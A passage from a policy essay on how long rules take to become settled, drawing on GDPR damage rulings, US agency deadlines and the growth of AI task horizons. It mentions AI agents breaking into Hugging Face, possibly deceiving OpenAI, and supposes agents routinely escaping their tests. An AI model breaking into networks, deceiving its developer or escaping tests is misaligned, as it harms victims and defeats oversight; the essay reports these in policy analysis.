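The EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018. It gives people a right to compensation if a breach of the regulation causes them "material or non-material damage". Non-material damage can include distress, but the regulation does not specify how much distress is enough, or whether a breach alone counts as damage. National courts disagreed, and some rejected claims they considered too minor.

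The Court of Justice first answered these questions on 4 May 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political preferences. One man learned that it had linked him to a party he disliked, and he asked for €1,000 because he felt offended and exposed. The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, so he had to show he had suffered damage. But it also held that national courts cannot require the damage to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

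About three of the five years passed before Austria's supreme court referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2021, and the other two passed before that court ruled. The Court of Justice cannot interpret a regulation on its own initiative. A person first has to suffer harm, sue, and reach a judge who thinks the answer is unclear.

The ruling also left open whether fear that criminals might misuse stolen data can count as damage. The Court held that it can in December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. National courts still set the amounts, so companies have a clearer idea of what counts as damage than of how much they would have to pay.

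Companies had to obey the regulation throughout this period, and regulators fined many that did not. The same can happen with the AI Act. If the Court takes as long to rule on "serious incident" in Article 55 as it did on "damage", counting from when the Commission can first impose fines, the first ruling will come in July 2031. Guidance or an amendment could narrow the disagreement sooner.

### What made some rules faster?

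**Existing legal authority** is the most plausible cause of speed, because an agency cannot lawfully act without it. Every binding order that took effect within three weeks of an event relied on a statute already in force. But the nuclear and automated driving orders show that authority did not guarantee speed. It also did little to shorten the final interval if the statute fitted badly, as export law arguably did in Anthropic's case.

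**A deadline** should matter more if missing it has a consequence. Without a set date, a US agency need only act "within a reasonable time", as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* notes. A date in a statute often achieves little more. The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) found that agencies met fewer than half of the rule-making deadlines Congress set over about two decades. The study attributes this to unrealistic dates and the lack of any penalty for missing them. The R Street Institute reports that agencies met nearly 80% of court-ordered deadlines.

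Officials who defy a court risk being held in contempt, which probably explains part of this gap. But a court usually sets a date only after an agency has missed an earlier one, and by then staff may have done much of the work. Outsiders can sometimes get a court to order an agency to meet a statutory deadline. In a 2013 case, a California federal court enforced rule-making deadlines against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Mastrodimos, 2023).

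The European cases in the table are partly consistent with this explanation. The Commission approved the Code of Practice and adopted the NIS2 thresholds barely in time, although missing the deadline would have had a clear consequence only for the Code. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided the TikTok case just before the ban was due to start, while CISA missed its CIRCIA deadline.

Statistical studies support a smaller effect of deadlines than these examples suggest. *Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) analysed federal data on agency actions and found that deadlines generally make agencies faster, but only by a "modest" amount. Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which might have taken longer without them, so comparing rules with and without deadlines could understate the benefit. Agencies with deadlines are also more likely to issue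 interim final rules, so they save some of that time by skipping the usual public comments.

The GAO's figures have the same problem. Congress or a court set a time frame for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine averaged 55 months, compared with about 100 for the other 49. But for at least three of the nine, Congress had also exempted OSHA from some procedures, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the deadlines.

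Rushing can make a rule worse. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* describes one study in which the Environmental Protection Agency produced better analyses when it had more time, and another which found that FDA officials facing deadlines were more likely to approve drugs they should have rejected. OSHA's fastest standard in the GAO's data, a 1989 update of limits on hazardous substances, took 15 months, but a court later struck it down because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance.

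**Agreement on the definition** can shorten the time to adoption or the time to a settled meaning. Borrowing California's text probably helped Illinois pass its law quickly, but Illinois also copied the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", whose meaning is unsettled. The SEC used "material", which already had an agreed meaning, so there was little to clarify afterwards.

Legislators can vote sooner if they leave a phrase vague. EU governments and the European Parliament could agree that data protection law should compensate "non-material damage" without agreeing on what the term meant, and courts then spent years on that question. Precedent does not guarantee speed either, since the Commission's second set of NIS thresholds came no faster than its first.

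**The number of bodies that can block a rule** may affect how fast it becomes authoritative. The SEC could act alone but CISA could not, and the EU's AI Act had to satisfy both the Parliament and the member states' governments. But the Yackees' finding on White House review suggests that an extra reviewer does not always add delay.

As a single bill, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors split it up, and the House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, and in September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing there in November. A single committee that won't schedule a hearing can hold up a bill as effectively as eight. It is therefore more useful to find out which bodies object than to count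 those that could.

**The number of regulated companies** also doesn't consistently explain how long a rule takes. CISA's proposal covered far more organizations than the SEC's rule, which fits the idea that rules covering more organizations take longer. But NHTSA waited 1,199 days before sending its order to just over 100 companies. Article 55 became enforceable 1,929 days after the Commission's proposal, although the Code's drafters had expected it to cover very few developers.

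How much the regulated companies differ probably affects the speed of rulemaking more than how many there are. OSHA and CISA both have to write rules that cover very different industries. Frontier developers do similar work with similar equipment, so an AI incident rule should be quicker to write if legislators keep it separate from rules for hospitals, banks and employers. Article 55 was part of a much larger law and had to wait for the rest of it.

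**Good incident data** can change an agency's mind almost immediately, as satellite evidence did for the FAA in 2019. It can also save time before a rule is proposed. Officials at the federal mine safety agency told the GAO that inspecting every mine at least twice a year helps them make rules. OSHA staff researching a new standard can generally visit only workplaces whose owners agree. The benefit is reported by officials rather than measured, but regular access would plausibly help.

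Governments studying frontier AI are closer to OSHA's position, since even METR saw only the records OpenAI chose to share. Singer and colleagues hope California's experience will inform federal policy, but the state's high reporting threshold limits what others can learn from it. Officials must also be able to use the data to settle the question the rule raises. More logs from the Hugging Face break-in could show whether the agents deceived OpenAI, but not how much extra risk counts as "material".

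**Public alarm** mainly shortens the first interval. After an explosion killed 78 coal miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, Congress passed a mine safety law the next year. The Bureau of Mines, which had typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972. Yackee and Yackee attribute the increase mostly to the new law. The attack on Colonial Pipeline led to an emergency directive in 20 days and contributed to CIRCIA's passage within a year.

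But alarm fades while agencies are still drafting rules, and CIRCIA's rule was still unfinished long after the pipeline reopened. Alarm is not always necessary, since all three state AI laws passed before the Hugging Face break-in. By early December 2026, almost five months after the break-in began, it had led to guidance, lawsuits and bills, but no new binding duty to report in the United States.

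### Can rules keep up with AI progress?

Several researchers measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR calls this a model's time horizon and usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year rule-making, a 64-fold increase. At that rate, if a model could handle 16-hour tasks when an agency began work, its successor could handle 1,024-hour tasks, about six months of full-time work, by the time the rule was ready.

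The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 times |

All three rates have some support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for the period since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a similar figure, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

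The trend may not last another two years. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short, so it may be hard to tell whether the newest models still follow the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord expects it to slow appreciably from 2027. Extending the trend over OSHA's average of 93 months would give 23 doublings, or growth of more than eight million times, which is implausible. A horizon 64 times longer also does not make a model 64 times more dangerous, since the measure is based mostly on software tasks and doesn't account for safeguards.

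Even the slowest of these rates would cause problems for rules that describe the technology. Compute thresholds can stop covering the most dangerous models as training methods change, and a list of required tests goes out of date when every new model passes them. Detailed safeguards can become outdated even sooner. TSA rewrote its technical measures for pipelines after a year, in an industry that changes much more slowly than AI.

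Definitions based on a comparison, such as SB 53's "materially increased" risk, can weaken even if their wording stays the same. If agents escape from their tests every month and developers come to regard this as normal, each new escape will seem to add less risk than the first did. A fixed baseline would prevent this.

Reporting deadlines stay useful for longer, though they can also become too slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a 72-hour deadline starting at the first intrusion would have expired around the time the attack ended. If future agents can do the same damage in an afternoon, a report after 72 hours will help investigators but come too late to stop the attack.

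Rules about people's responsibilities stay useful the longest. A developer whose agents have entered a company's network should tell the company and keep the logs, whether the agents can work alone for an hour or a month. Thresholds based on harm exclude near misses, but they are also fairly durable, because a death or a financial loss means the same thing whichever model caused it.

Broad legal standards such as reasonable care adjust without an amendment, so a precaution that was excessive in 2026 may be the minimum by 2028. However, what the standard requires can remain uncertain until a court rules. A fixed duty to notify victims avoids that uncertainty and would probably still make sense after a two-year rule-making. The main drawback would be that developers didn't have to disclose incidents during those two years.
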